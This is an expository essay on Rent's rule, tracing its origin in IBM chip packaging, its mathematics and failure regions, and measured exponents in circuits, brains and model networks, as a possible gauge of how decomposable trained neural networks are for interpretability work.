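# Rent's rule as a test of how decomposable trained neural networks are

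## Rent's rule and the question put to trained networks

Rent's rule is an empirical power law from computer engineering that relates the number of connections crossing the boundary of a block of circuitry to the number of components inside it. The number of boundary connections usually grows more slowly than the number of components. For example, a block with ten times as many logic gates (the elementary switching circuits of a computer) needs perhaps four times as many boundary connections. The power law's exponent, called the Rent exponent, describes this growth and varies from circuit to circuit. Neuroscientists have since measured the same exponent in nervous systems.

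An artificial neural network is also a large collection of connected parts, but training rather than a designer determines how those parts work together. Researchers would like to know whether such networks can be divided into pieces that a person can study one at a time, and the Rent exponent is a candidate measure of this.

### Rent's memoranda and the 1971 paper

E. F. Rent wrote two internal memoranda at IBM, dated 28 November and 12 December 1960, about the packaging of the 1410 and 1401 computers. Both machines carried their transistors on small plug-in cards that sat in a chassis. One worry was that a board might run out of pins before it ran out of room for circuits.

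Lanzerotti, Fiorenza and Rand (2005), in *Microminiature packaging and integrated circuitry*, reproduced Rent's memoranda and described his method. For each chassis of the 1410, Rent counted the logic circuits in use and left out the spares. He then counted the edge connectors, leaving out those that only carried a signal across the chassis without reaching its logic and those that passed the chassis's own signals on to its neighbour. He plotted circuits and connectors on log–log paper and drew a line by hand. Lanzerotti and colleagues read an exponent of 0.67 from that line, and an intercept equivalent to about four connectors for a single circuit. The evidence was rough, and when Rent added four chassis from the 1401, he described the new points as "quite scattered".

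Landman and Russo (1971), also of IBM, made the rule widely known with a study of how to partition logic graphs, which represent circuits as networks of gates and wires. According to *On the Intrinsic Rent Parameter and Spectra-Based Partitioning Methodologies* (Hagen, Kahng and colleagues, 1994), Landman and Russo used an algorithm to divide large real circuits into blocks many times, with different limits on block size and pin count. For each division, they plotted the average number of pins against the average block size on log–log axes. The exponent was the slope of a straight line through the points, and their values ranged from 0.47 to 0.75.

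Rent took his counts from hardware already divided into cards and chassis, whereas Landman and Russo let an algorithm choose the blocks. Measuring a neural network requires Landman and Russo's approach, because the network does not come already divided in this way.

### The formula

The rule is

T = t·n^p

Here n is the number of components in a block, and T is the boundary count, the number of connections between the block and everything outside it. The Rent coefficient t is the average number of connections of a single component, since T = t when n = 1. The Rent exponent p lies between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms gives log T = log t + p·log n, a straight line with slope p. Changing t moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

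Suppose t = 4 and p = 0.6. A block of 10 gates then has about 16 boundary connections (4 × 10^0.6). A block of 100 gates has about 63, and a block of 1,000 has about 252. With p = 1, the figures would be 40, 400 and 4,000.

Ten separate blocks of 10 gates have about 160 boundary connections in total, but merging them produces a block of 100 gates with only 63. The other 60% or so are now inside the larger block (a wire between two of the small blocks counts once at each end), and someone working with that block as a unit can ignore them. Merging ten blocks of 100 into one of 1,000 hides 60% again. The relationship is a power law because this fraction stays the same from level to level.

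Hagen and colleagues give a simple example of each extreme. A shift register is a chain of cells along which data moves one step at a time. Only the ends of the chain connect to anything else, however long it is, so p is about 0. A latch circuit that loads all its data in parallel needs new connections for every new cell, so p is about 1.

The exponent also depends on what is counted, so a boundary count means little without knowing the counting method. Lanzerotti and colleagues proposed an updated count for modern chips that includes every input and output of every gate, so an inverter adds two and a two-input gate adds three. They point out that a set of designs with the same mix of gate types must then have an exponent of exactly 1. This result follows from the way the connections are counted, whether or not the designs contain any modules.

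### What chip designers use it for

Engineers value the rule because it gives them estimates before a layout exists. Most directly, they use the number of gates planned for a chip to estimate how many connections its package must provide. A National Academies report on electronic packaging recommends the rule for this purpose, as a way to allow for differences in architectural style between chips. Lanzerotti et al. quote an IBM colleague who credited Rent's work with influencing the partitioning and wiring decisions for the multi-chip modules of the 3081, a 1980 computer.

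The other main use of Rent's rule is estimating wire length. Hagen and colleagues summarise a model by W. E. Donath in which n gates sit on a square grid. Average wire length grows as n^(p − 1/2) when p is above one half, and stays roughly constant when p is below it. Going from 10,000 gates to a million would therefore lengthen the average wire by a factor of 1.6 at p = 0.6 and by 3.2 at p = 0.75. Donath's predicted lengths differed considerably from the real ones but generally rose and fell with them, so they are good enough for ranking two designs but much less reliable for estimating how much area a design needs.

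*Rent's Rule Estimate of Wire Length*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes, gives exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 as a rule of thumb for most general subsystems. The table shows 1990 values that Lanzerotti and colleagues reprint, and its last column is calculated from the formula.

| Design type | Coefficient t | Exponent p | Boundary connections at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static memory (SRAM) | 6 | 0.12 | 18 |
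| Microprocessors | 0.82 | 0.45 | 52 |
| Gate arrays | 1.9 | 0.50 | 190 |
| Chip and module | 1.4 | 0.63 | 464 |

Memory has the lowest exponents because doubling a memory chip's capacity takes only about one more address line. High-performance logic has higher exponents, a finding that Hagen and colleagues credit to later work by Russo. Exponents can also vary widely within a category. Lanzerotti and colleagues list six units of control logic from a single microprocessor, with exponents from 0.30 to 0.69.

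The figures in the table come from counting the pins of whole designs, which Lanzerotti and colleagues call the external interpretation. In the topological interpretation, one repeatedly partitions a single design and fits the line to the pieces. Only the topological interpretation is much use for a neural network, because the number of inputs and outputs can stay the same however large the network's interior grows.

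### Where the power law holds and where it fails

The straight line fits a middle range of block sizes, which engineers call Region I. Landman and Russo noticed that it fails for the largest blocks, a range called Region II, where the boundary count falls below the line. The count must fall because a block containing half the circuit can connect only to the other half, and a block containing the whole circuit has no boundary connections except the circuit's own external pins.

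Stroobandt (1999), in *On an efficient method for estimating the interconnection complexity of designs*, confirmed both ranges and reported a third, previously undescribed range, Region III. A later tutorial by Stroobandt (2001) places Region III at the small end of the plot, where blocks have few gates and few terminals. The pin count of a block of three or four gates presumably depends more on the particular gates in it than on how the circuit is organised.

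The Rent exponent is the slope in Region I only. If a fit includes points from the other regions, its slope mixes the network's organisation with the effects of its boundary and its smallest parts.

Even within the middle range, a single slope may not hold. Ozaktas (2004), in *Information flow and interconnections in computing*, reports that some engineers had dismissed the rule as invalid for most contemporary computers. He thought much of the argument was misguided because the critics expected one exponent to hold from gates up to whole machines. In his generalisation, the exponent p may change from level to level and may jump at certain points, such as the edge of a chip. When p stays roughly constant over a large range of sizes, the system is self-similar, meaning that its larger blocks relate to their surroundings in the same way as its smaller blocks.

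### Near-decomposability

The reason to care about boundary connections outside engineering comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, a social scientist, observed that complex systems very often consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, as cells form tissues and tissues form organs. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them.

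His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has evened out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it affects the others only through its average temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

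Simon also thought that nested systems were easier to build, and he illustrated this with two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to put down their work when the telephone rings, which makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. The first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins them in tens into larger units, and joins ten of those into a watch. The second assembles all 1,000 parts in one go. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon did not treat this number as a serious estimate for biology, but he did conclude that complex forms appear much sooner when there are stable intermediate ones.

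Modularity also helps when changing an existing system. In an interview about brain networks, the psychiatrist Ed Bullmore told Freiberger (2010, *Wiring up brains*) that it lets a complex system change one module at a time without threatening the functions of the others.

This structure also makes a system easier to study. Someone who wants to know how two molecules interact can usually ignore how each nucleus in one affects each nucleus in the other. But Simon left open whether the world is comprehensible because it is hierarchic, or only looks hierarchic because people fail to notice the parts that are not. Researchers who look for modules in a network and find them may likewise have missed the parts that are not modular.

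Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) connected Simon's idea to Rent's rule in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*. They treated Rent's power law and the "modules-within-modules" of computer chips as two aspects of the same self-similar design, and looked for both in brains. The two ideas differ in that Simon's concerns the strength of interactions, while Rent's rule concerns the number of connections and how it changes with scale. A system that is nearly decomposable at every level should have a boundary count that grows slowly, but it is less obvious that a slowly growing boundary count implies nested modules.

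### Trained networks and the people who study them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest designs each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Programmers choose the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, but the role of each neuron emerges during training, which leaves no record of which parts of the network do what.

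Most large language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so an early layer can affect a much later one without a dedicated wire between them. Simon found a similar case in economics, where most industries depend strongly on only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. He had to loosen his definition to allow for this. Transformers may need similar treatment, because a naive wiring diagram would connect every layer to every other through the residual stream.

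Single neurons are often poor units of study because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent something identifiable, such as a place name or a programming error.

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes and how. Researchers identify features and trace how some influence others to produce an output. They then test the explanation by intervening. For instance, they may suppress a feature and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. They do this partly for safety, to find hidden faults in a model before people rely on it. The work is laborious, and explaining a small network well doesn't show how much labour a network a thousand times larger would take.

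Decomposability would help here. If features fall into groups that exchange little information, different people or programs can each study one group and summarise it for the others. The work cannot be divided this way if every group depends on the details of every other.

Counting connections, as a chip designer does, will not settle which case holds. In a standard layer every neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, so the count depends on the architecture and training does not change it. Hardly anyone has measured a Rent exponent on a trained network by any method. The available evidence consists of measurements on circuits and nervous systems, studies that used other methods to measure modularity in trained networks, and what can be derived from stated assumptions.

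We need to answer two questions from that evidence. Does a trained network's Rent exponent, for some defensible choice of parts and connections, measure hierarchical modularity, meaning modules nested within modules over several levels? And can we use the exponent to predict how the effort of interpreting a network grows with model size?

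## What the exponent says about structure

In the earlier example with p = 0.6, merging ten blocks hid about 60% of their connections. The same reasoning gives a general formula relating the exponent to the share of connections hidden. Applying this formula to simple networks shows what we can and cannot conclude from a high or low exponent.

### Deriving the exponent from merging

Take b blocks of n components each, and suppose every block has T boundary connections. Side by side, they have bT in total. Joining them makes a share s of those connections internal, so the merged block has b(1 − s)T. Rent's rule gives the same quantity as t(bn)^p, which is b^p times T. Therefore

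b^p = b(1 − s), and p = 1 + log_b(1 − s)

If two blocks merge and a quarter of their connections become internal, then 2^p = 1.5 and p is about 0.585. If none become internal, p is 1. If half do, the merged block has as many boundary connections as each block had alone, and p is 0.

The exponent depends on both s, the share of connections hidden by a merge, and b, the number of blocks merged. If a merge hides half of the connections, the exponent is 0 for two blocks, 1/2 for four and 2/3 for eight. Merging four blocks is equivalent to two rounds of merging pairs, and each round has to hide only about 29% of the remaining connections to hide half overall.

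Conversely, a share that stays constant at every scale produces a power law, as Greenfield showed in *Communication Locality in Computation* (2010). Greenfield also gives a version for a block that grows a few components at a time, where p is the number of boundary connections a new component adds divided by the average number per component already in the block. With the earlier values of t = 4 and p = 0.6, a block of 1,000 gates has about 0.25 boundary connections per gate, and the next gate adds about 0.15.

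We can use the boundary counts to check whether s is constant from level to level. Ozaktas defines a local exponent for this, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the count at one block size and the count at half that size. These local values are erratic in many graphs but vary fairly smoothly in computer circuits and natural systems.

Partzsch and Schüffny (2009), in *On the routing complexity of neural network models*, built a network in which a single power law, and so a single exponent, could not describe both the connections within groups of neurons and the links between groups. The network had groups of five fully connected neurons on a 10 × 10 grid, with four links from each group to other groups. These links went to neighbouring groups in one version and to random groups in another.

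### Exponents of simple graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. The simplest case is a chain, such as the shift register. Joining two stretches of a chain hides two of their four boundary links, so the combined stretch still has two, and p is 0. Greenfield's example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, so any stretch of the calculation takes in two numbers and passes on two.

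In a square grid, each node is linked to its four neighbours. A 10 × 10 square has 40 boundary links, so four such squares have 160 in total. The merged 20 × 20 square has 80, so half have become internal and p = 1/2. In a cubic grid, a cube with sides of 10 nodes has 600 boundary links, so eight such cubes have 4,800 in total. The merged cube has 2,400, which is again half, but p = 2/3 because eight blocks were merged instead of four (b = 8).

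Greenfield finds an exponent of 2/3 for matrix multiplication too. Multiplying two N × N matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2N³ arithmetic operations, while only 3N² numbers enter or leave the calculation.

A tree's exponent depends on how the tree is divided into blocks. Suppose every node has one parent and k children. Greenfield proves that a connected patch of n nodes from the tree's interior has (k − 1)n + 2 boundary links, which makes p = 1. But a whole branch, meaning a node with all its descendants, has only one link to the rest of the tree, whatever its size, so blocks made of whole branches give p = 0. An algorithm that looks for cuts crossing few links will choose branches, so Greenfield's value fits the interior of an infinite tree better than a finite tree. Ozaktas suggests defining a graph's exponent as the lowest that any division can achieve, but warns that there may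 be no efficient way to find that division.

In a sparse random graph, each node has a few links to nodes chosen at random from the whole network. Merging two arbitrary blocks of 1,000 nodes in a network of a million makes only about 0.1% of their connections internal, because nearly every link goes to nodes outside both blocks. The exponent tends to 1 as the network grows.

| Graph | Blocks merged (b) | Share hidden (s) | Exponent p | Dimension D |
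|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Square grid | 4 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Cubic grid | 8 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 3 |
| Tree, cut into whole branches | 2 | about 0.5 | about 0 | about 1 |
| Sparse random graph | 2 | near 0 | near 1 | no finite value |

A pattern of connections can have a high exponent without being random. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm in signal processing, has a completely regular pattern built from smaller copies of itself. Greenfield counts N·log₂N operations to transform N values, with 2N values entering or leaving. The local exponent is about 0.88 when N doubles from 1,024 and about 0.93 when it doubles from a million, and it keeps rising towards 1 as N grows.

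Measured exponents for small model networks come close to the theoretical values. *Resolving structural variability in network models and the brain* (Klimm, Bassett and colleagues, 2013) compared 13 kinds of model network, each with 998 nodes and about 27 links per node. A network that linked the closest pairs of nodes scattered at random in a three-dimensional box had an exponent of 0.644, compared with 2/3 for an ideal cubic grid. A uniformly random network had an exponent of 0.953, compared with a limit of 1.

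### The exponent as a dimension

The last column of the table comes from geometry. Ozaktas points out that the perimeter of a square grows as the 1/2 power of its area, and the surface of a cube as the 2/3 power of its volume. In D dimensions the power is (D − 1)/D. If the number of nodes in a block stands for volume and its boundary count for surface, then

p = 1 − 1/D, and D = 1/(1 − p)

D need not be a whole number, and it describes the pattern of links rather than the space the network occupies. A flat chip, for example, can hold a circuit with p = 0.75, which gives D = 4. When p is close to 1, small changes in p change D a lot. D is about 17 at p = 0.94, 20 at p = 0.95 and 25 at p = 0.96, so reporting p is safer for networks with high exponents.

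Some researchers state the relation only as an inequality, p ≥ 1 − 1/D, which makes 1/(1 − p) an upper limit on the dimension. Data from Klimm and colleagues support this caution. The group also estimated dimension by box counting, which counts how many boxes of each size are needed to cover the network. For the network of scattered points, box counting gave 2.7 and the exponent implies 2.8. For a network of nested modules, box counting gave 4.1, but the exponent of 0.898 implies almost 10.

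### Separators and expanders

A separator is a set of links or nodes whose removal divides a graph into two parts of roughly equal size. Graph theorists have studied how small separators can be, and their results explain both ends of the scale. Ozaktas shows that if a graph and all the pieces it splits into have separators that grow as n^p, where n is the number of nodes, the graph essentially follows Rent's rule with exponent p.

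The best-known result is the planar separator theorem, which Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan published in 1979. It applies to planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. Removing at most about 2.8√n nodes (about 2,800 for a million nodes) can always divide a planar graph of n nodes into separate parts, none with more than two thirds of the nodes. If no node has more than a fixed number of links, the number of links to cut also grows no faster than √n, and repeating the division gives an exponent of at most about 1/2. This holds for every such graph, whether or not it contains anything a person would recognise as a module.

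Expander graphs are the opposite case. They are sparse, but every group of up to half the nodes has at least h boundary links per node, where h is a fixed positive number. If h is 0.5, a block of 1,000 nodes has at least 500 boundary links and a block of a million has at least 500,000. A better partitioning algorithm cannot get below this minimum. Random graphs in which every node has at least three links are almost always expanders.

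An expander can still produce a measured exponent slightly below 1. A line with t = 4 and p = 0.9 stays above 0.5 boundary links per node until blocks reach about a billion nodes, so a fit over smaller blocks would not show the limit. Finite size also distorts fits in other ways.

### Low exponents without modules

The square grid has an exponent of 1/2, far below that of a random graph, but it has no modules. A straight border across a 100 × 100 grid crosses 100 links wherever it is drawn, so no position is a more natural place to divide the grid than any other.

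In a modular network, the position of the border between blocks matters a great deal. Suppose there are two groups of ten nodes, with every pair inside a group linked and a single link between the groups. A border between the groups crosses one link. If the border moves so that a node with no link to the other group is on the wrong side, it crosses ten. The Rent exponent does not measure this difference, because it depends only on how the number of links crossed by the best cuts grows with block size. A low exponent therefore shows that a network can be divided by cutting relatively few links, but not that it has natural parts.

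A network can also have modules when its exponent is high. Suppose 1,000 nodes form 100 groups of ten, and each node has links to the other nine in its group and to one random node elsewhere. A single node has 10 boundary links, half a group has 30 and a complete group has 10 again. Merging groups makes almost none of their boundary links internal, so from that size upwards the number of boundary links roughly doubles whenever the number of groups doubles, and p is close to 1. The modules appear as a bump in the curve at one block size and don't change its slope at larger sizes. Klimm and colleagues measured a similar network, made of fully connected groups of four with random links between them. Its exponent was 0.952, almost the same as that of the random network with no groups.

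Nested modules can have almost any exponent. Suppose modules pair up to form larger modules, which pair up in turn, over many levels, and each node has λ times as many links to its partner module at each level as at the level below. Each merger then leaves a fraction λ of the connections external, and p = 1 + log₂λ. With λ = 0.7, p is about 0.49. With λ = 0.9, it is about 0.85. With λ = 1, it tends to 1, but the network is still modular. Each node has the same number of links to its partner module at every level, while the partner module doubles in size, so the chance of a link between any two particular nodes halves.

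A design for neuron-like hardware comes close to this last case. Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018), in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, arranged 8,100 neurons in sectors of 81, regions of 25 sectors and a module of four regions. On average, a neuron had 17.1 incoming links from its own sector, 17.8 from the rest of its region and 17.6 from other regions. Two neurons in the same sector were therefore about 23 times as likely to be linked as two in different sectors of one region. Shainline and colleagues calculated an exponent of 0.99, which looks too high, because counting boundary connections from the same averages gives about 0.91 from neuron to sector and 0.78 from sector to region. The second value is probably low because there are only four regions. Even so, 0.91 is well above a grid's exponent, although the network is built in levels.

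Klimm and colleagues built a nested network by joining groups of four into groups of eight, then 16 and so on, with links becoming sparser at each level. Its exponent was 0.898, which by the merging formula means that joining two blocks made about 7% of their external connections internal. In the network of scattered points, which has no designed modules, the figure was about 22%. Treating a low exponent as evidence of nested modules would therefore rank these two networks in the wrong order.

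Rentian scaling is nevertheless often read as a sign of hierarchy. *Comparing two classes of biological distribution systems using network analysis*, for instance, treats it as a sign of "a type of hierarchical organization". This is fair if it means only that the network can be cut in similar ways at every scale, but that is also true of a grid.

Being able to divide a network by cutting few links is useful in itself to someone trying to understand it. A 10 × 10 square of a grid has 0.4 boundary links per node and a 100 × 100 square has 0.04, so larger pieces depend relatively less on their surroundings and are easier to study separately. But the grid's wiring gives no indication of where to divide it, and no reason to expect each piece to have a function that someone could summarise. The exponent is therefore better evidence about decomposability than about hierarchical modularity.

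### Coefficient, modularity and normalised cut

Three other numbers are easy to confuse with the exponent. The first is the Rent coefficient t. If every link in a square grid becomes three parallel links, t rises from 4 to 12 and every boundary count triples, but p stays at 1/2. Partzsch and Schüffny found almost the same exponent, 0.976 and 0.974, for two published models of brain circuitry. The coefficients were 258 and 134, because the first model had about twice as many connections.

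The coefficient can matter more than the exponent at practical block sizes. A block of 100 components has 120 boundary connections in a network with t = 12 and p = 0.5, but about 50 in a network with t = 2 and p = 0.7. The first network has fewer boundary connections per block only when blocks have more than about 7,800 components.

Newman's modularity, written Q, scores one particular division of a network into groups. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links were random but every node kept its number of links:

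Q = Σ [e/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum is over the groups, m is the number of links in the network, e is the number of links inside a group, and d is the number of link ends at the group's nodes. Q is near 0 for a division no better than chance and approaches 1 when nearly all links are inside many small groups.

Normalised cut, which comes from image segmentation, also scores a single split of a network into groups. For each group, it divides the number of links leaving the group by the group's total number of link ends, and adds up the results. Lower values mean cleaner splits. Some studies of trained networks have used it to measure how well neurons cluster.

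Rent's rule connects these measures. In a network that follows it exactly, a fraction n^(p − 1) of the link ends in a block of n nodes lead outside the block, and this fraction is the block's contribution to the normalised cut. If the whole network has N nodes in equal blocks of n, then Q is roughly 1 − n^(p − 1) − n/N. The coefficient cancels out of both expressions, so neither measure can replace it. Both measures also depend on block size. In a square grid, a block of 100 nodes contributes 0.1 to the normalised cut and a block of 10,000 contributes 0.01, although the organisation is the same at both sizes. Comparing the normalised cuts of networks of different sizes can therefore mislead.

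Two networks can also have nearly the same Q but very different exponents. A 100 × 100 grid divided into 25 squares has a Q of about 0.92 and p = 1/2. The network of 100 groups of ten has a Q of about 0.89, but its p is close to 1 for blocks larger than a group.

In real networks, the exponent and Q are only loosely related. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017), in *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks*, measured both on nine networks, including a power grid, a worm's nervous system and several circuits. Under one rule for where Region II begins, the two had very little correlation. Under another, networks with higher Q tended to have lower exponents (rank correlation −0.44), but with only nine networks, that could easily be chance (p = 0.095).

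### Testing for nested modules

Nesting has to be tested for directly, because a single Rent exponent cannot measure it. Bassett and colleagues tested for it separately from measuring the exponent. They used the Louvain algorithm to search for the division of a network with the highest Q, then checked whether that Q was higher than in random networks. They repeated the test on each module, using random networks of the same size, and then on the smaller modules inside it until the result was no longer significant. The number of levels with a significant result is a direct measure of nesting.

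But a grid would also pass this test. After the 100 × 100 grid is split into 25 squares, each square can be split into 16 smaller ones with a Q of about 0.78. Both scores are higher than those of random graphs with the same number of nodes and links. The problem also arises in more realistic networks. *Resolving Structural Variability in Network Models and the Brain*, the journal version of the comparison by Klimm and colleagues, reports a Q of 0.615 for a human brain network. Q was higher, at 0.7, when the same regions were linked only to their nearest neighbours.

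Scoring better than a random network is therefore not enough to show that a network has distinct modules. A further check is to rerun the algorithm from a different starting point and see whether the borders stay in the same places. In a grid, many different borders score almost equally well, so they should move from run to run. In a network with distinct modules, they should mostly return to the same places, because moving a node to the wrong side would cut many more connections. Running the procedure on a grid-like network of similar size would show how much apparent nesting can arise just because few connections cross each cut.

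Community detection can also miss nested modules that exist, because they may take a form that the algorithm handles badly. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the topological sources of robustness against invasion* (2016), Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues applied the Louvain algorithm to Internet2, an academic computer network, and to an artificial hierarchical network made by repeating one simple rule. On Internet2, the algorithm came close to the actual communities and even suggested better places for some connections. It was less effective on the artificial network, even though that network was hierarchical by construction.

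## Exponents measured in brains, cells and model circuits

Bassett and colleagues measured the exponent and tested for nested modules in the same four networks, so their results show how well the two agree. One was a benchmark computer chip with 440 logic gates. Another was the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. This network had 277 neurons, with a link between any two that share a synapse, a contact through which neurons signal to each other.

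The other two were networks of the human brain, in which each node is a region of tissue instead of a neuron. The first was based on MRI scans of 259 volunteers and linked two of 104 regions if their grey matter volumes rose and fell together from person to person. The second was based on scans of five volunteers made with diffusion spectrum imaging (DSI), which traces bundles of nerve fibres. DSI gave the probability of a fibre connection between any two of 1,000 regions, and the network included only the most probable links.

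### Real networks against rewired ones

The program hMetis split each network into halves, quarters and so on, cutting as few links as it could each time. The slope in Region I gave the topological exponent. For each real network, Bassett and colleagues also measured ten control networks with the same numbers of nodes and links but random wiring. The table gives the exponents with their 95% intervals, and the last column shows how many levels of modules the Louvain algorithm found.

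| Network | Nodes | Exponent | After random rewiring | Levels of modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip | 440 | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) | 4 |
| Worm | 277 | 0.77 (0.71–0.83) | 0.79 (0.74–0.84) | 4 |
| Human, MRI | 104 | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) | 0.82 (0.76–0.88) | 2 |
| Human, DSI | 1,000 | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.86 (0.81–0.91) | 3 |

In all four pairs, the real network had a lower exponent than its randomly rewired version. The chip's two intervals barely overlap, so its difference is probably real, but the worm's overlap almost entirely. By the merging formula, joining two blocks of the worm's network makes about 15% of their boundary connections internal, compared with 14% after rewiring. For the chip, the figures are 17% and 12%.

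The controls had exponents between 0.79 and 0.86, so 1 is the wrong baseline for small networks. Without its control, the worm's 0.77 would look like clear evidence of structure. The exponent also depends on the method, since Klimm and colleagues got 0.953 for a random network of about the same size and density as the DSI network.

The claim that these networks contain nested modules therefore rests on the separate community analysis. Bassett and colleagues found four levels in the worm, although its exponent was hardly different from that of random wiring. Their standard was fairly low, since they called a network hierarchical if its first-level modules themselves had significant modules, but it did test for nesting. *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, a later review, omits this test and treats the exponent itself as "an indication of the presence of hierarchical order".

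Bassett and colleagues also rewired each network to use as little wire as possible. They left every node in its place, connected all the nodes with the shortest possible set of links, and added the next shortest links until the density matched the original. The exponents fell to between 0.43 and 0.59. Real brains and chips lie between these networks and randomly linked ones. Bassett and colleagues concluded that brains evolved to use some extra wiring because it allows a more complex pattern of connections. The result is a warning for anyone using the exponent to look for modules, because replacing a brain's own links with the shortest available ones lowered the exponent below that of the evolved brain.

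The human values also depend on the scanning method. DSI tends to miss long connections, which may lower the exponent, and matching grey matter volumes are only indirect evidence of a connection. In *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience*, Betzel, Seguin and Puxeddu (2025) object more generally to networks of brain regions because the links are estimates that cannot be checked against known true values, and a region may not correspond to any functional unit. An artificial network's weights are known exactly, so only the second problem applies to it.

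### Predicting white matter across mammals

Bassett and colleagues then used exponents from human brains to predict how white matter volume scales with grey matter volume across other mammals. Grey matter contains the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses, while white matter consists of the long fibres that connect distant regions. Larger brains have proportionally more white matter. Two studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that white matter volume grows as a power of grey matter volume, with an exponent of 1.22 in one study and 1.24 in the other.

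For this step they used the physical exponent. To measure it, they placed 5,000 boxes of random size at random positions in the brain, counted the regions inside each box and the links crossing its sides, and left out any box containing half the regions or more. The fitted exponent was 0.828 for the MRI network and 0.782 for the DSI network.

The derivation converts both sides of Rent's rule into volumes. Suppose the brain is roughly a sphere and W is its volume of white matter. The area of a cross-section through the white matter then grows as W^(2/3). If each unit of this area carries the same number of connections in every species, then T also grows as W^(2/3). Let G be the volume of grey matter. If each unit of grey matter holds the same number of processing elements, then n grows in proportion to G. Substituting both into T = t·n^p gives

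W^(2/3) ∝ G^p, and so W ∝ G^(3p/2)

The MRI exponent predicts a power of 1.24, which matches the recorded values. The DSI exponent predicts 1.17, which is a little low, and Bassett and colleagues suspect that missing long connections are the cause. The randomly rewired networks had physical exponents of 0.874 and 0.925, which would predict 1.31 and 1.39. The real wiring therefore predicts the recorded values better than random wiring, which is some evidence that the exponent is informative. However, the MRI network's topological exponent, 0.75, would have predicted only 1.13.

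Small errors in the Rent exponent matter over a large range of sizes. For a brain with 1,000 times as much grey matter, the MRI exponent predicts about 5,300 times as much white matter. The DSI exponent differs by less than 0.05, but its prediction is nearly 40% lower, at about 3,300 times. The recorded powers give 4,600 to 5,200 times.

The prediction also needs several assumptions:

- The density of connections in white matter and the density of processing elements in grey matter are the same in all mammals.
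- White matter does not swell enough in larger brains to matter. Bassett and colleagues checked this and judged the effect small.
- All mammals share the same Rent exponent and the same coefficient.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which they could not test because they had measured only humans. They wanted comparable scans from other species, but building an MRI network like theirs would require more than 200 animals of each species. They also used published volumes to predict a lower exponent for the cerebellum than for the cortex, but could not check this because their MRI data did not include the cerebellum.

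The match also calls for caution because the relation between grey and white matter was already well known, so this was an explanation of old data, not a prediction. In addition, earlier geometric models had arrived at a power of about 4/3 without using Rent's rule. Later counts contradicted those models' assumption that the number of neurons under each unit of cortical surface is constant, but the models still show that getting close to 1.23 does not prove a particular mechanism.

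Beiu and Ibrahim (2008) had used the same volumes but, according to Bassett and colleagues, took the power relating white to grey matter to be the Rent exponent itself. With the recorded values this would give an exponent above 1, which is impossible if merging blocks can only hide connections. Bassett and colleagues objected that numbers of nodes and connections do not grow in direct proportion to volume, which is why their own derivation includes the factor of 3/2. Partzsch and Schüffny objected instead that an estimate from whole-brain volumes reflects how many connections there are but not how they are distributed. The conversion formula does not fully answer this, because volumes from many species cannot show how the connections inside any one brain are arranged. Only the human scans provide evidence about that.

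This is still the closest precedent for measuring an exponent on a small model and using it to forecast something about a larger one. Doing the same for trained networks would require an exponent that stays the same as models grow, and a justified way to convert boundary connections into the quantity being forecast.

### Simulated circuits

Partzsch and Schüffny studied whether models of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses, would still fit on a chip or in a skull if they were made much larger. The two published models of brain circuitry mentioned earlier had exponents close to 1. This is much higher than 2/3, the most that three-dimensional space can accommodate without wiring that gets longer or denser as the network grows. Both models consist of a few groups of neurons with uniformly random links within and between them. Modellers often wire neurons at random because nobody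 has finer data, so these exponents reflect the lack of data more than the structure of brains.

In a third model, which had more local structure, 1,000 neurons were scattered over a square, each with a fibre of fixed length pointing in a random direction. Each neuron connected to all the neurons within a small radius of its fibre's end. The exponents ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 for different fibre lengths. When the length was zero, the boundary count stopped rising in proportion to block size at about ten neurons, close to the 11.3 neurons expected within the radius. Longer fibres moved this bend to larger blocks. The position of the bend thus indicated the size of a local neighbourhood, which cannot be determined from the exponent alone.

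Partzsch and Schüffny also measured HMAX, a model of how the visual cortex recognises objects, which has successive layers like a simple artificial network. They generated a reduced version with 1,434 neurons and 43,290 connections. Each layer was a rectangular grid, and neurons were more likely to connect to nearby positions in other layers, with a wider spread in the higher layers. The Rent exponent was 0.916, and the boundary count levelled off only for the largest blocks.

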